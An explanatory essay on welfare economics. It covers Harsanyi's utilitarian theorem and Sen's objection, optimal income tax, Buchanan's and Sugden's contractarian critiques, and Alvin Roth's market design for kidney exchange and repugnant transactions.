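John Harsanyi thought economists could do better than list the possible formulas. In 1955 he argued that anyone who accepts some modest principles about risk has to combine people's welfare by adding it up. Utilitarians had never given much of an argument for adding. Hilary Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham told his readers to sum the good and the bad and take the balance, but never said why summing was right.

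The theorem has three premises:

1. Each individual ranks lotteries over outcomes in line with the axioms of expected utility.
2. Society's ranking of the same lotteries obeys those axioms too.
3. If every individual finds one lottery at least as good as another, society does too, and if somebody also finds it better, society finds it better.

Among the axioms is independence, which requires that mixing the same chance of some third prospect into two options does not change which of them is better. From the three premises it follows that society ranks outcomes by

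W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ,

where Uᵢ is the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility of person i, measured from choices under risk as on Binmore's thermometer, and every weight aᵢ is positive.

None of the premises involves addition, so the sum is surprising. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) shows where it comes from with an example in which Ann and Bob receive fruit. Both like coconuts least, but Ann would like an apple and Bob a strawberry. The example sets society's utility at 0 when both get coconuts, then compares two lotteries, each decided by a fair coin toss.

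With the first toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. With the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Either way, Ann has a one-in-two chance of an apple and Bob has a one-in-two chance of a strawberry, so neither cares which toss is used. By the third premise, society must be indifferent too.

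Society also maximises expected utility, so half of W(both happy) must equal half of W(only Ann happy) plus half of W(only Bob happy). Cancelling the halves gives

W(both happy) = W(only Ann happy) + W(only Bob happy).

If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann has anything at stake, so society must rank the lotteries as she does. If Ann thinks an apple is as good as a 60 per cent chance of a banana, society must value giving her the apple at 60 per cent of the value of giving her the banana. The value society puts on what Ann gets is therefore her own utility multiplied by a constant, her weight. The same holds for Bob, so the total is a weighted sum of their utilities.

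Harsanyi had reached a similar conclusion in 1953 by another route, which resembles the veil of ignorance that Coyne wanted to add to Harris's theory. An impartial observer must choose between policies without knowing who she will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. If she gets Ann's place, she also gets Ann's tastes. She is rational, so she maximises her expected utility, which is the average of everybody's. In the council's town she has a one-in-three chance of belonging to each group, which gives her 6.67 under P, 6.33 under Q and 6 under R, so she picks P. Rawls put people behind a similar veil but thought they would choose by the worst case, which departs from standard decision theory and would lead them to R.

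### Is the sum a sum of well-being?

The premises don't fix how much weight each person gets, because individual utilities have no common unit. The choice of weights can put R ahead of P, as it did when the poor's row was multiplied by ten. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's argument supports at most "weighted utilitarianism". Gustafsson and Kowalczyk fix the weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. That principle makes sense only if we can compare people's well-being.

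In the 1970s, Amartya Sen raised a deeper objection, that utilities taken from choices between lotteries need not measure how well people's lives go. This is why he refused to count Harsanyi as a utilitarian. Sen wrote that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such". John Weymark sharpened the point in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). Economists represent preferences by expected utility because it is convenient, but the same numbers stretched unevenly describe the same preferences equally well. If we stretch everybody's numbers this way, the formula for society is no longer a plain sum.

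Suppose the figures in the council's table correctly measure well-being, and the residents are cautious. Each would be indifferent between a life at 4 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 16, although the gamble's average is 8. Their utilities are then the square roots of their well-being, so a life at 4 has a utility of 2, halfway between the utilities of 0 and 16, which are 0 and 4. The council can accept all of Harsanyi's premises, add up the residents' utilities with equal weights, and still reach a prioritarian result, choosing Q.

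Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that Harsanyi needs a further premise, but they think the theorem is important even without it. It shows that if well-being is comparable and everyone counts equally, the right attitude to inequality between people must match the right attitude to risk within one life. People who are neutral about risks to their well-being should then have a utilitarian council, and cautious people should have a prioritarian one.

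Anyone who wants society to be more averse to inequality than people are to risk has to give up one of Harsanyi's premises. Suppose two risk-neutral people can either have 5 each for certain or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. Each expects 5.5 from the toss, so both prefer it. But ranking outcomes by the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, which favors equality, puts the certain option first, because the sum is 4.47 without the toss and 3.32 with it, however the coin lands.

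Matthew Adler, a legal scholar and leading defender of prioritarianism, accepts the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but rejects it for risky prospects like this one. On his view, the two people's agreement carries little weight because everyone knows that one of them will end up at 0. Other critics reject the second premise because they think society should care whether a lottery distributes chances fairly.

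Harsanyi never accepted Sen's objection. He complained that Sen would have us choose policies by adding up these utilities while refusing to call them welfare, which he described as a "camouflage operation". Sen had already written in 1976 that his own welfare numbers came from introspection and did not have to be reflected in anyone's choices. Others have since defended Harsanyi's position better than he did.

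The most direct argument would show that a gamble is good for a person exactly when it raises her expected well-being. Her utility would then be a straight-line function of her well-being, and the sum of people's utilities would be utilitarian. But this implies that an even chance of doubling or losing all your future well-being is as good for you as keeping what you have, which few people believe. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument. Harsanyi's premises and impartiality together imply that the same attitude to risk is right for everybody. If there has to be one correct attitude, neutrality looks less arbitrary than any particular degree of caution.

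Greaves argues that Sen's question has less content than it seems. Someone who says that one box is twice the size of another might mean twice the volume, the height or the area of a side. She thinks the early utilitarians' talk of amounts of well-being was similarly vague. Harsanyi proposed a way to make it precise, then asked whether utilitarianism, read that way, was true. He had not confused utility with some other quantity that was already well defined.

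This defence works only if there is no other good way to compare gains in well-being, and Adler thinks there is one. He favours building the scale from direct judgments about differences, without using lotteries. For example, a person might judge whether going from one life to a second is a bigger improvement than going from the second to a third. Someone who can make such judgments can give Sen's question a clear meaning.

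In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) address Sen's objection that Harsanyi had no independent notion of utility. They start with a utilitarian who adds up well-being on a scale that does not depend on risk, and suppose that this utilitarian also ranks lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that, given some technical assumptions, the utilitarian's scale must match the one based on choices under risk, up to the choice of zero and unit. Any other observer who meets the conditions must then use a weighted sum of well-being.

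A utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's conditions therefore can't also say that Harsanyi's utilities measure the wrong thing. The proof doesn't give anyone else a reason to become a utilitarian, and the authors say they aimed to answer Sen's critique, not to establish utilitarianism. The example of the cautious residents doesn't contradict the proof, because a utilitarian who added up their well-being would sometimes have to overrule a gamble they all agreed on, which would violate the third premise.

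### Setting taxes

Economists have used this method most on income tax. In 1971 the economist James Mirrlees asked what tax schedule would maximise a social welfare function if the government could see what people earn but not what they are able to earn. A utilitarian government that could see ability could tax it directly. When it sees only earnings, a talented person who faces a high tax rate can work less and look like someone with less talent. The objective is W, the options are all possible tax schedules, and the constraints are the revenue the state needs and the way people respond. Mirrlees admitted that he had expected the utilitarian approach to support high tax rates, and that it had not done so.

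A simpler tax shows how facts and values enter separately. Suppose the state taxes all income at a single rate t and returns the money in equal grants. Suppose too that the tax lowers everyone's earnings in the same proportion, and that the grants don't affect how much people work. The best rate is

t = (1 − g) / (1 − g + e).

Here e is the percentage by which earnings rise when the share people keep of each extra pound rises by 1 per cent. g is average income, weighted by how much society values an extra pound for each person, divided by the unweighted average.

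Suppose a society has three groups of equal size with incomes of 80, 30 and 10 thousand pounds, so the average is 40 thousand, and e is 0.25. If an extra pound counts the same whoever gets it, g is 1 and the best rate is zero. If only the poorest group counts, g is 10 divided by 40 and the best rate is 75 per cent. If an extra pound counts twice as much for the middle group as for the richest, and three times as much for the poorest, the best rate is about 54 per cent. With the same weights, the best rate drops to about 37 per cent if people respond more strongly and e is 0.5. Economists can estimate e from data, but not how much an extra pound should count for each group.

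In the standard approach, the social welfare function and people's utilities determine how much an extra pound to each person is worth. In 2016, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed choosing these "welfare weights" directly, so that they can reflect ideas of fairness that no sum of utilities captures. For example, society might give less weight to a rich person whose income came from luck than to one who worked for it, or less weight to a benefit claimant who would work if there were no benefits. A tax reform is an improvement if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses.

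This brings the method closer to how people argue about taxes, but economists can use weights of this kind only to evaluate small changes to an existing tax system. The weights can identify a system that no small reform would improve, but they don't rank all possible systems, as a social welfare function does. The best system might be very different from the existing one.

### Economics as a moral science

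All the formulas applied to the council's table depend only on well-being, a restriction Sen called welfarism. Backhouse, Baujard and Nishizawa (2020), in *Revisiting the history of welfare economics*, point out that if people cared only about their own incomes, and the form of government did not affect those incomes, a welfarist could not take into account whether they lived in a democracy or a dictatorship. According to Backhouse and colleagues, economists have often endorsed welfarism in theory but also appealed to equality, rights and freedom when advising on real problems.

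Atkinson thought that economists had become worse at noticing when they were doing ethics. None of the 46 regular articles in the *Economic Journal* for 2006 discussed the criteria for judging welfare, although he found several in the first 15 alone that reached conclusions about welfare. In his 2003 presidential address to the American Economic Association, Robert Lucas described adding up everyone's gains as the general logic of the subject, as if this were uncontroversial.

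Technical choices also contain unstated values. Lucas discounted future utility at 5 per cent a year in his work on business cycles, while Nicholas Stern argued in his report on climate change that only a very low rate is justified. Atkinson calculated in 2008 that well-being in 2025 would count for less than half as much as present well-being at Lucas's rate, but almost as much at a very low rate.

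Atkinson's own proposal for measuring a country's progress was a similar small technical change, but made openly. National accounts use the ordinary average of incomes, and he suggested using the geometric mean instead. If we apply the formula to income with γ = 1, the geometric mean is the income that, if everyone received it, would be as good as the actual distribution. For two people with incomes of 10 and 40, the ordinary average is 25 and the geometric mean is 20. Average household income in the United States grew by a fifth between 1990 and 2006, but the geometric mean barely rose.

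Atkinson took his title from John Maynard Keynes, who told a colleague in 1938, disagreeing with Robbins, that economics was essentially a moral science. Atkinson did not want economists to agree on a formula, because a single person may care about both happiness and liberty, and different people hold different theories of justice. He therefore thought it made no sense to speak of *the* welfare consequences of a policy. An economist advising the council should show it what follows from Bentham's, Rawls's and Sen's views, and where their recommendations differ.

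## Economists who reject the search for a social maximum: Buchanan and Sugden

James Buchanan, an American economist who won the Nobel prize in 1986 for his work on political decision-making, rejected the kind of advice that Atkinson wanted economists to give. So does Robert Sugden, a British behavioural economist who met Buchanan in 1977 and has built on his work since. They argue that a town isn't a person, so nobody owns its total well-being and nobody has the job of raising it. This objection would stand even if every figure in the council's table were exact.

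Buchanan and Sugden criticized the search for a social maximum within economics, not Harris's version of it, and Buchanan published the first of their arguments 56 years before Harris's *The Moral Landscape*. Few economists reviewed the book, and the reviews Harris thought best came from philosophers. The economist Russ Roberts talked with Harris on Harris's podcast about goods that share no common measure and the problems of judging acts only by their consequences. He also interviewed Harris for EconTalk's *Sam Harris on Meditation, Mindfulness, and Morality* (2023), but neither conversation was a review. *Bad Philosophy and the Technocratic Nightmare*, a libertarian review, comes closest to Buchanan's complaint. It argues that a state can be guided only by scientists, not by science itself, and that Harris would give those scientists dangerous power.

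### A society is not a person

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of turning individual rankings into a social ranking can meet a few conditions that look reasonable. One condition is that the social ranking should be as consistent as a rational person's, so that if the town prefers Q to P and P to R, it should prefer Q to R. In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, Buchanan (1954) asked why anyone should expect this of a town. We can ask one person to make her own preferences consistent. But Buchanan wrote, in a passage that Sugden quotes in *What should economists do now?*, that asking the same of a group gives it "an organic existence apart from that of its individual components".

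Buchanan didn't think inconsistent majorities were a defect. If a different majority can overturn a policy the next year, policies stay provisional and no group has to remain on the losing side. He saw voting and the market as ways of making decisions that both grew out of an individualism "which presumes no social utility" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017).

Buchanan also objected to how economists imagine their audience. Following the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, he pointed out that only a benevolent despot would have both the wish and the power to follow advice to maximise social welfare. Anyone who thinks of society as free people dealing with each other should find that an odd person to advise.

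The 1954 argument is stronger against Arrow's social ranking than against the social welfare functions of the previous section. A councillor who ranks P, Q and R by the sum of square roots is stating her own ethical judgment, and she can require that judgment to be consistent without supposing that the town has a mind. But the argument about the despot still applies to her, because she has not explained why her ranking should bind residents who disagree with it.

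### Exchange instead of allocation

Buchanan set out his alternative in a 1962 presidential address to the Southern Economic Association, published in 1964 as "What Should Economists Do?". He objected that Lionel Robbins's definition of the economic problem, as the allocation of scarce means among competing ends, leaves out whose ends they are. Edgeworth's problem about fuel and engines makes sense because one person has the fuel and wants the energy. Buchanan called problems of this kind applied mathematics or managerial science. In the passage that opens Essential Scholars' *What Should Economists Do—and Not Do?* (2023), he asked economists to put the theory of markets, rather than the theory of resource allocation, at the centre of their subject.

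Buchanan understood markets as people with different interests finding terms on which they can cooperate. Suppose one neighbour has spare bread and another has spare firewood. An outsider who wanted to compute the best distribution would need to know how much each neighbour values both goods and how to compare their valuations, but the neighbours only need to agree on a swap. Buchanan therefore denied that the market is a tool for reaching a separately defined social goal. He wrote that it "is not a means toward the accomplishment of anything" and is just the name for these exchanges. Like Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist who stressed how widely knowledge is scattered, he thought that economists who treat a market as the solution to a set of equations miss the process that produces the solution.

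In Sugden's reading, Buchanan objected to treating the combined result of many people's decisions as though one person had chosen it, not to optimisation itself. A shopper with a budget faces a maximising problem, and economists can model it as one.

Buchanan extended the idea of exchange to goods that households can't buy individually. Following Wicksell, he wanted people to consider a public project at the same time as the way of paying for it, so that those who benefit share the cost on terms they accept. Suppose a footbridge costs 90 and is worth 50 to the well-off, 30 to those on middle incomes and 20 to the poor. If each group pays 30, the poor lose 10 and should refuse. If the groups pay 45, 27 and 18, they cover the cost and everybody gains. But each group then has a reason to understate what the bridge is worth to it.

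### The view from nowhere

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden borrows the phrase "the view from nowhere" from Thomas Nagel. Mitrouchev explains it in *Normative Economics Without the Concept of Preference* as the viewpoint of a single person who is not a member of the society being assessed. Welfare economists adopt this viewpoint when they write W, and then address their conclusions to an imagined autocrat who is impartial and kind. It is easy to look at Harris's landscape from the same viewpoint, although each person on it lives only her own life.

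Sugden's alternative is contractarian: he judges social arrangements by whether each person living under them could have reason to agree to them. The economist advises those people directly, and must be able to tell them that an agreement among all of them would serve each person's interests. In *The behavioural economist and the social planner*, Sugden (2013) says that both the planner and the contract are literary conventions built on very simple models of politics. He therefore doesn't claim that citizens literally sign a contract, and he can't dismiss the planner merely for being imaginary.

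The economist Arnold Kling, reviewing the book for Econlib, compares Sugden's adviser to a mediator. Economists who want lower carbon emissions usually recommend a carbon tax. A mediator would propose a bargain in which everyone pays the tax and some of the revenue compensates people the tax hurts, such as coal workers.

Sugden took his title from John Stuart Mill, which is awkward because Mill was a utilitarian. In *Reconciling the liberal tradition in normative economics*, Qizilbash (2021) points out that Mill asked people to be as impartial between their own happiness and that of others as a benevolent spectator, and also wrote that "society is not founded on a contract". Qizilbash still thinks Sugden's defence of the market has deep roots in Mill, who held that individuals are the final judges of their own interests and that trading nations gain from one another's prosperity. Sugden agrees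 that he adopted Mill's defence of the market without its utilitarian premises.

### Why opportunity and not preference

An adviser who has to offer everyone an advantage needs to say what an advantage is. For most welfare economists, it is getting what you prefer. Sugden rejects this definition because of evidence from his own field that people's choices depend on things that don't affect their welfare. In a cafeteria, for example, customers take more of whatever is displayed most prominently. If the same customer takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is in front, it is unclear which she prefers.

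In *Nudge*, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler argue that a cafeteria customer prefers whatever she would choose with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control, and that the manager should arrange the counter accordingly. Sugden replies that nobody has shown that such hidden preferences exist. He thinks the theory assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone human being. Buchanan worried in 1991 that once economists separate people's preferences from their choices, a third party can claim to know those preferences better than the people themselves do, and Sugden thinks this has now happened.

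Sugden's reply to his critics, *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, discusses an experiment by Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi. They described the same investment in two ways, by its final payout and by its annual rate of return, and asked people what it was worth to them today. When people who misunderstood compound interest gave two different answers, the researchers treated the answer based on the payout as correct. Sugden objects that investment firms use both descriptions and that neither is more correct than the other.

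Sugden is right about the descriptions, but the researchers have a point about the people who read them. An investment that doubles 100 in ten years grows by about 7.2 per cent a year. Someone who forgets that interest earns interest will expect only 172 from that rate, and she would probably want to be told of her mistake. Sugden doesn't object to telling her, but he does object to calling her choice wrong because she lacks the mathematics that economists use.

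Sugden replaces preference satisfaction with opportunity as his criterion. Having more options to choose from is in your interest, he argues, whatever your preferences turn out to be. He compares this to choosing a pension at thirty. You don't know whether at seventy you'll want a world cruise, care for dementia, or money to leave to stray dogs, but you can already see that a larger pension is better than a smaller one. Sugden also wants Coke to stay on the menu, even though he chose coffee over it hundreds of times in five years.

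Buchanan valued liberty on the grander ground that people want to be free so that they can become who they want to be. Sugden thinks Buchanan was mistaken to rest the case for liberty on this, because many people have no plan to remake themselves, and an argument addressed to every citizen has to include a reason for them too.

Comparing one person's opportunities is easy when the larger set contains everything in the smaller one. To judge a whole economy, Sugden asks whether every group of people can make any feasible trade among themselves that they might all accept. He proves that a competitive market in equilibrium passes this test, and the proof doesn't require anyone to have consistent preferences. Individuals can still lose under this test. Suppose a new road lets two villages trade, and bread is cheaper in the second. The baker in the first village earns less and can afford less,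 even though the villagers can now make more trades with each other. Sugden accepts that markets don't work by unanimous consent, and says outright that they can't be fair.

Mitrouchev gives the example of Jane, who can choose between fruit and cake today and again tomorrow, and wants to remove cake from tomorrow's options. The criterion ranks the set with the cake higher, although Jane ranks it lower and her judgment is supposed to be final. Sugden admitted in the book that his analysis leaves this problem aside, and later conceded that he had been "perhaps too casual" in doubting how often people have it.

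### Putting P, Q and R to the residents

The council's figures measure well-being, which Sugden would not use. But if each group's opportunities rise and fall with its figure, P passes the Pareto test. It is still a bad offer to the middling and the poor, who would gain nothing by agreeing to it and could reasonably hold out for a share. Under Q or R, the well-off would have to agree to a loss of 1 or 3.

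A mediator would instead look for a deal that every group has a reason to accept. A smaller tax cut combined with a few clinics, for example, might leave the three groups at 10, 7 and 3, a gain of 1 each. But such a deal may not exist, and if several do, the contractarian argument doesn't settle which to choose. Leaving the groups at 11, 6.5 and 2.5 would also benefit everyone, and the well-off, who can live comfortably without a deal, are in a good position to insist on it.

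People can also agree on rules before they know which decisions will follow. In the chapter *Individual Rationality in Social Choice* of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask whether the group or the individual is the real decision-maker, and over the whole book they answer that it is the individual. The more people's consent a rule requires, the less risk each person runs of a decision that harms her, but the longer everybody spends bargaining. Someone who can't tell which future votes she will lose might therefore accept simple majorities for most matters and demand near-unanimity for the few that could ruin her. If all three groups had accepted majority voting on these terms, the council could adopt Q, which beats P, R and the present state by two groups to one.

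The well-off might also accept Q itself as a standing rule if they could become poorer. Suppose a well-off family thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of staying where it is and a 20 per cent chance of ending up in each of the other groups. Compared with no change, Q costs it 1 if it stays, and brings it 1 if it becomes middling and 2 if it becomes poor. The expected loss and the expected gain are both 0.6, so the family breaks even. If its chance of staying well-off is lower, it gains on average. R costs the well-off 3, so the chance would have to be below 40 per cent for the family to gain. A cautious family would accept either rule at a somewhat higher chance of staying well-off. Harsanyi's impartial observer would prefer both rules to the present state, but real families know roughly where they stand, and one that is certain to stay rich has no reason to agree to either.

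### The starting point, the officials and the outside view

This gives the richest group a veto over any change that makes it worse off, however it came by its advantages. Buchanan's answer was that we start from here, not from some other place. Sugden follows him and holds that people can bargain from a starting point they recognise as a fact without thinking it fair. But he goes further than Buchanan's answer requires. According to Qizilbash, Sugden thinks a market economy will last only if each citizen, at every stage of life, can expect to benefit from it, and that this requires redistributive taxes that act as partial social insurance. The poor therefore get some protection, but how much depends on what would keep them willing to take part, and a utilitarian or a prioritarian might think they should get more.

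Officials also make choices for other people every day, and Kling wonders whether bargaining among so many people is feasible when a government could just decide. Sugden allows officials to act as the citizens' agents, within limits the citizens would accept. Most people will admit they don't read the small print when they renew their insurance, so they can sensibly authorise a regulator to make the important clauses stand out. Fuel-economy standards for cars, Sunstein's favourite case, are harder to justify this way. Sunstein supports them because he thinks buyers pay too little attention to running costs. Sugden asks whether the buyers agree, since if they don't, a contractarian can't defend the standards as being for the buyers' own good. Protecting other people from exhaust fumes is a separate argument.

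Brennan and Kliemt, in *Sugden's community of advantage*, think that Sugden has not escaped the outside view. They argue that when he says opportunity is good, he is either judging from nowhere or relying on a non-negotiable norm that people must respect one another's choices. Sugden replies that, like a financial adviser who recommends the larger pension, he is telling people what is to their advantage, not what matters morally, and that they can ignore him.

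That is a fair reply for an adviser whose clients are already known, but it doesn't settle who the clients should be. Harris's landscape includes every creature that can suffer, and some of them, such as pigs and children who will be born fifty years from now, can't agree to anything.

Brennan and Kliemt also note that people's votes can differ from their purchases. Sugden accepts this, and finds it quite credible that residents of a small town would vote to protect its old shops and then drive to the new hypermarket. He claims no greater authority for what people want in markets than for what they want as voters. He says he is addressing them as participants in markets, whereas the residents will be voting when the council puts P, Q and R to the town.

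## Economists who solve one moral problem at a time: Alvin Roth and market design

Atkinson's adviser shows the council several formulas, and Sugden's mediator helps the residents strike a bargain. Alvin Roth, an economist at Stanford, usually starts instead with something almost everyone agrees is a problem, such as patients dying for want of a kidney, and looks for rules under which fewer of them would die. He does this without describing the best society or waiting for people to agree about morality.

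Roth works in market design. Economists in this field write the rules by which people find each other and make deals, often where prices can't or shouldn't decide who gets what. He shared the 2012 Nobel prize with Lloyd Shapley. Besides his work on kidneys, his projects include the systems that assign new American doctors to hospitals and children to schools in New York and Boston, according to the introduction to his Thought Economics interview.

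### Deals that other people want to stop

In *Moral Economics* (2026), Roth writes about what he calls repugnant transactions. The surgeon Michael Rees quotes the book's definition in a review that Roth reprints in *Moral Economics reviewed in American Journal of Transplantation* (2026). A transaction is repugnant if everyone taking part wants it, other people think it should be illegal for moral or religious reasons, and those other people can't tell it has happened unless somebody tells them. For example, a Californian who objects to eating horsemeat can't tell that her neighbour had some for dinner, whereas a man who lives above a noisy bar can hear what he is complaining about.

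California made it a crime to sell horsemeat for people to eat after 60 per cent of voters backed a ban in 1998. Roth distinguishes this kind of objection from disgust. The ban has a purpose only because some Californians would like to eat horsemeat, whereas no law has to stop restaurants from selling drinks made from other people's saliva, because nobody would buy them.

Repugnance also changes over time. Charging interest was once illegal, while indentured servitude was acceptable. But a designer has to work with the attitudes people have now. In his 2007 paper *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, Roth argued that distaste for certain deals is as real a constraint as technology. A surgeon can't use a kidney that the patient's immune system will reject, and in most countries a hospital can't buy kidneys. In the council's optimisation problem, Roth would treat people's moral objections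 as constraints, whereas a welfare economist would include them in the objective, if at all.

The law is not always a good guide to what those objections are. Roth and his colleagues surveyed people in Germany, Spain, the Philippines and the United States, whose laws on surrogacy and kidney exchange differ widely. Large majorities in all four countries wanted both to be legal.

### Judging a ban by what it causes

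Roth says in *A Nobel Economist Explains Why Some Markets Make Us Uneasy* that "we can't afford to judge our policies just by their intentions". His favourite example is that American law punishes both drug dealers and contract killers severely, but heroin is easy to buy and contract killers are very hard to hire. Stanford's *What happens when markets collide with morality?* (2026) gives his figures of more than 100,000 deaths a year from opioid overdoses and about 20,000 murders, almost none by contract killers.

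Roth argues that bans on murder for hire work better than bans on drugs partly because murder has an unwilling victim, while both parties to a drug sale are willing. People are also less likely to report a drug buyer. Someone who hears a friend ask about heroin probably won't call the police, but she might if he asked about a hitman. Roth concludes that a ban needs wide social support to work well.

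The death figures don't show that the ban on heroin does more harm than good, because more people might die without it. Roth accepts that bans usually shrink a market even when they can't abolish it. He also cites Portugal, Oregon and British Columbia, which decriminalised possession of small amounts of drugs in 2001, 2020 and 2023 respectively. By 2024 all three were revising or reversing their policies. Roth says this is the market he least knows how to handle.

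The evidence on prostitution is more useful, because Rhode Island's lawmakers accidentally legalised indoor prostitution by passing a bill they had not thought through. Scott Cunningham and Manisha Shah found that sexual assaults and sexually transmitted infections fell as a result. That should matter to anyone who supports a ban in order to protect women, but not necessarily to someone who thinks selling sex is wrong whatever its effects. Roth distinguishes these two kinds of opposition and complains that people switch between them without noticing.

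Bans can also affect rich and poor couples differently. A rich couple from France or Spain, where surrogacy is illegal, can fly to California and hire a surrogate there, while a poor couple can't. Supporters might still accept this inequality to keep surrogacy rare. But if they defend the ban as a protection for the poor, they have to explain why its main effect on poor couples is to remove an option that rich couples keep.

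### How kidney exchange works

The 1984 National Organ Transplant Act forbids Americans to give "valuable consideration" for an organ. But a healthy person can live with one kidney, so many patients have a relative or friend who would donate one. The patient's body may still reject the kidney, either because the donor's blood type doesn't match or because the patient has antibodies against the donor's tissue. Hospitals used to send these incompatible donors home.

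Suppose a wife with type A blood wants to give a kidney to her husband, who has type B. In another couple, the wife has type B and her husband type A. Neither wife can donate to her own husband, but each can donate to the other's. If the couples swap, both men get a kidney without anyone buying one.

In the early 2000s, Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver worked out how to organise such swaps on a large scale. We can picture each patient and their incompatible donor as one point in a network, and draw an arrow from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give to the second pair's patient. A closed loop of arrows is a cycle. If every donor in a cycle gives a kidney to the next pair's patient, every patient in the cycle gets one.

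A computer program lists the possible cycles and chooses among them. Let x꜀ be 1 if cycle c goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't, and let w꜀ be the total weight of the transplants in it. The program then solves:

maximise the sum of w꜀x꜀ over all cycles, so that each pair belongs to at most one chosen cycle.

If every transplant has a weight of 1, the answer is the plan with the most transplants.

Most programmes also limit how long a cycle can be, often to three pairs. Nobody can enforce a promise to give a kidney, so if the operations took place one after another, a donor could back out once his wife had received a kidney. The pair that gave her the kidney would then have lost its donor's kidney and gained nothing. Surgeons therefore carry out all the operations in a cycle at about the same time. Each pair needs two operations, so a cycle of ten pairs would need twenty at once. The limit also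 makes it harder to calculate the best plan. Fast methods always find it if only swaps are allowed or if there is no limit at all. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case with a limit of three, although computer programs work well for pools of realistic size.

Someone who offers a kidney to any stranger who needs one can start a chain. This donor gives to the patient in one patient-donor pair, that pair's donor gives to the patient in the next, and so on. Each pair receives a kidney before it gives one, so if a donor backs out, the next pair doesn't get the kidney it hoped for but still has its own donor and can try again. Surgeons can therefore spread a chain over weeks or months. Roth reports that donors very rarely back out after their own patient has received a kidney, although economic models predict that many would.

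### Four pairs and a choice

Suppose a pool contains four pairs. The donors in pairs 1 and 2 can each give to the other pair's patient. Donor 2 can also give to patient 3, donor 3 to patient 4, and donor 4 to patient 2. This creates two cycles, a swap between pairs 1 and 2 and a three-way cycle among pairs 2, 3 and 4. Only one can go ahead, because both need donor 2, who can give only one kidney.

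The three-way cycle gives three transplants and the swap gives two. A program that maximizes the number of transplants picks the three-way cycle, and patient 1 gets no kidney. Both plans are Pareto improvements on doing nothing. But patient 1 is better off with the swap, and patients 3 and 4 are better off with the three-way cycle, so the Pareto test can't rank the two plans, and the choice depends on the weights.

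| What each transplant counts for | Swap (1 and 2) | Three-way cycle (2, 3 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| One point each | 2 | 3 |
| Years of life gained: 15, 10, 5 and 5 for patients 1 to 4 | 25 | 20 |
| Three points for patient 1, one for the others | 4 | 3 |

The second row adds up years of life much as a utilitarian adds up well-being, and it tends to favour young patients. The third could help a patient whose antibodies rule out nearly every donor and who may never get another chance. Prioritarians would partly support it if being hard to match makes her worse off than the others. The first row also rests on a moral judgment, though it looks neutral, because it treats every transplant as equally important whoever receives it. Roth can avoid choosing a formula for all of society, but somebody has to choose one for the pool.

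The choice also depends on facts, such as how often doctors find at the last minute that a kidney is unsuitable. If each planned transplant has a probability p of passing the final tests, and one failure cancels the whole cycle, the expected number of transplants is 3p³ for the three-way cycle and 2p² for the swap. The three-way cycle does better only if p is above two-thirds. At 0.8, the three-way cycle yields 1.54 transplants on average and the swap yields 1.28. At 0.6, the averages are 0.65 and 0.72.

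If a stranger can give a kidney to patient 1, nobody has to choose between the patients. Donor 1 then gives to patient 2, donor 2 to patient 3, donor 3 to patient 4, and donor 4 to somebody on the ordinary waiting list, so five people get kidneys.

### What exchange has achieved

The National Kidney Registry, which runs one of these exchanges in the United States, arranged 1,744 transplants in 2024 and has arranged more than 10,000 since it began in 2008. It expected to arrange about 30 per cent of American transplants from living donors in 2025. Other programmes also run exchanges, so these figures are not national totals.

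Exchange especially helps patients who are hard to match. Lentine, Smith and colleagues found in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* that 2.2 per cent of adults who received a kidney through paired donation in 2024 had antibodies against at least 98 per cent of donors, compared with 1.1 per cent of all adults who received a kidney from a living donor. Kidneys from living donors also last longer. Among recipients aged 65 or over, 79.8 per cent of kidneys from living donors were still working after five years, compared with 66.1 per cent of those from deceased donors.

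But the registry's 1,744 transplants are only about 6 per cent of the 27,660 that American surgeons performed on adults that year. Nearly 144,000 adults were on the waiting list at some point in 2024. Hospitals removed 3,743 of them because they had died and 4,901 because they had become too sick for surgery. Roth calls his work on kidneys "victory after victory in a war that we're losing", because more and more people need kidneys as a result of diabetes and high blood pressure.

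Kidney exchange also met some repugnance. When surgeons in Switzerland carried out Europe's first exchange in 1999, between a German pair and a Swiss pair, German newspapers called the German surgeon an organ trafficker. Germany and Brazil had allowed living donation only between relatives in order to prevent payment, which also ruled out almost all exchange. In the United States, lawyers wondered for years whether an exchange counted as payment, until Congress voted unanimously in 2007 that it didn't.

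### Stretching the limit

Roth and Rees have since promoted Global Kidney Exchange, which matches an American patient who can't find a compatible donor with a couple from a poorer country who can't afford surgery. *Felix Salmon, at Bloomberg, reviews Moral Economics* (Roth, 2026) quotes the story of a couple from the Philippines who joined a chain in 2015. The husband received a kidney from a donor in Georgia, and his wife gave one of hers to a man in Minnesota. Roth says that a transplant costs about as much as one year of dialysis, the treatment that keeps patients alive without a working kidney. An American insurer could therefore pay for both operations and recover the money within a few years.

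By Roth's account, a doctor who directed transplant policy at the World Health Organization said the husband had been exploited. When Roth answered that he would otherwise have died, the doctor exclaimed, "He should be dead!" A calmer critic could say that the couple had no other hope of treatment, so their consent is weak evidence that the terms were fair. That is a reason to improve the terms, for instance by guaranteeing them both lifelong medical care, rather than to cancel the operation.

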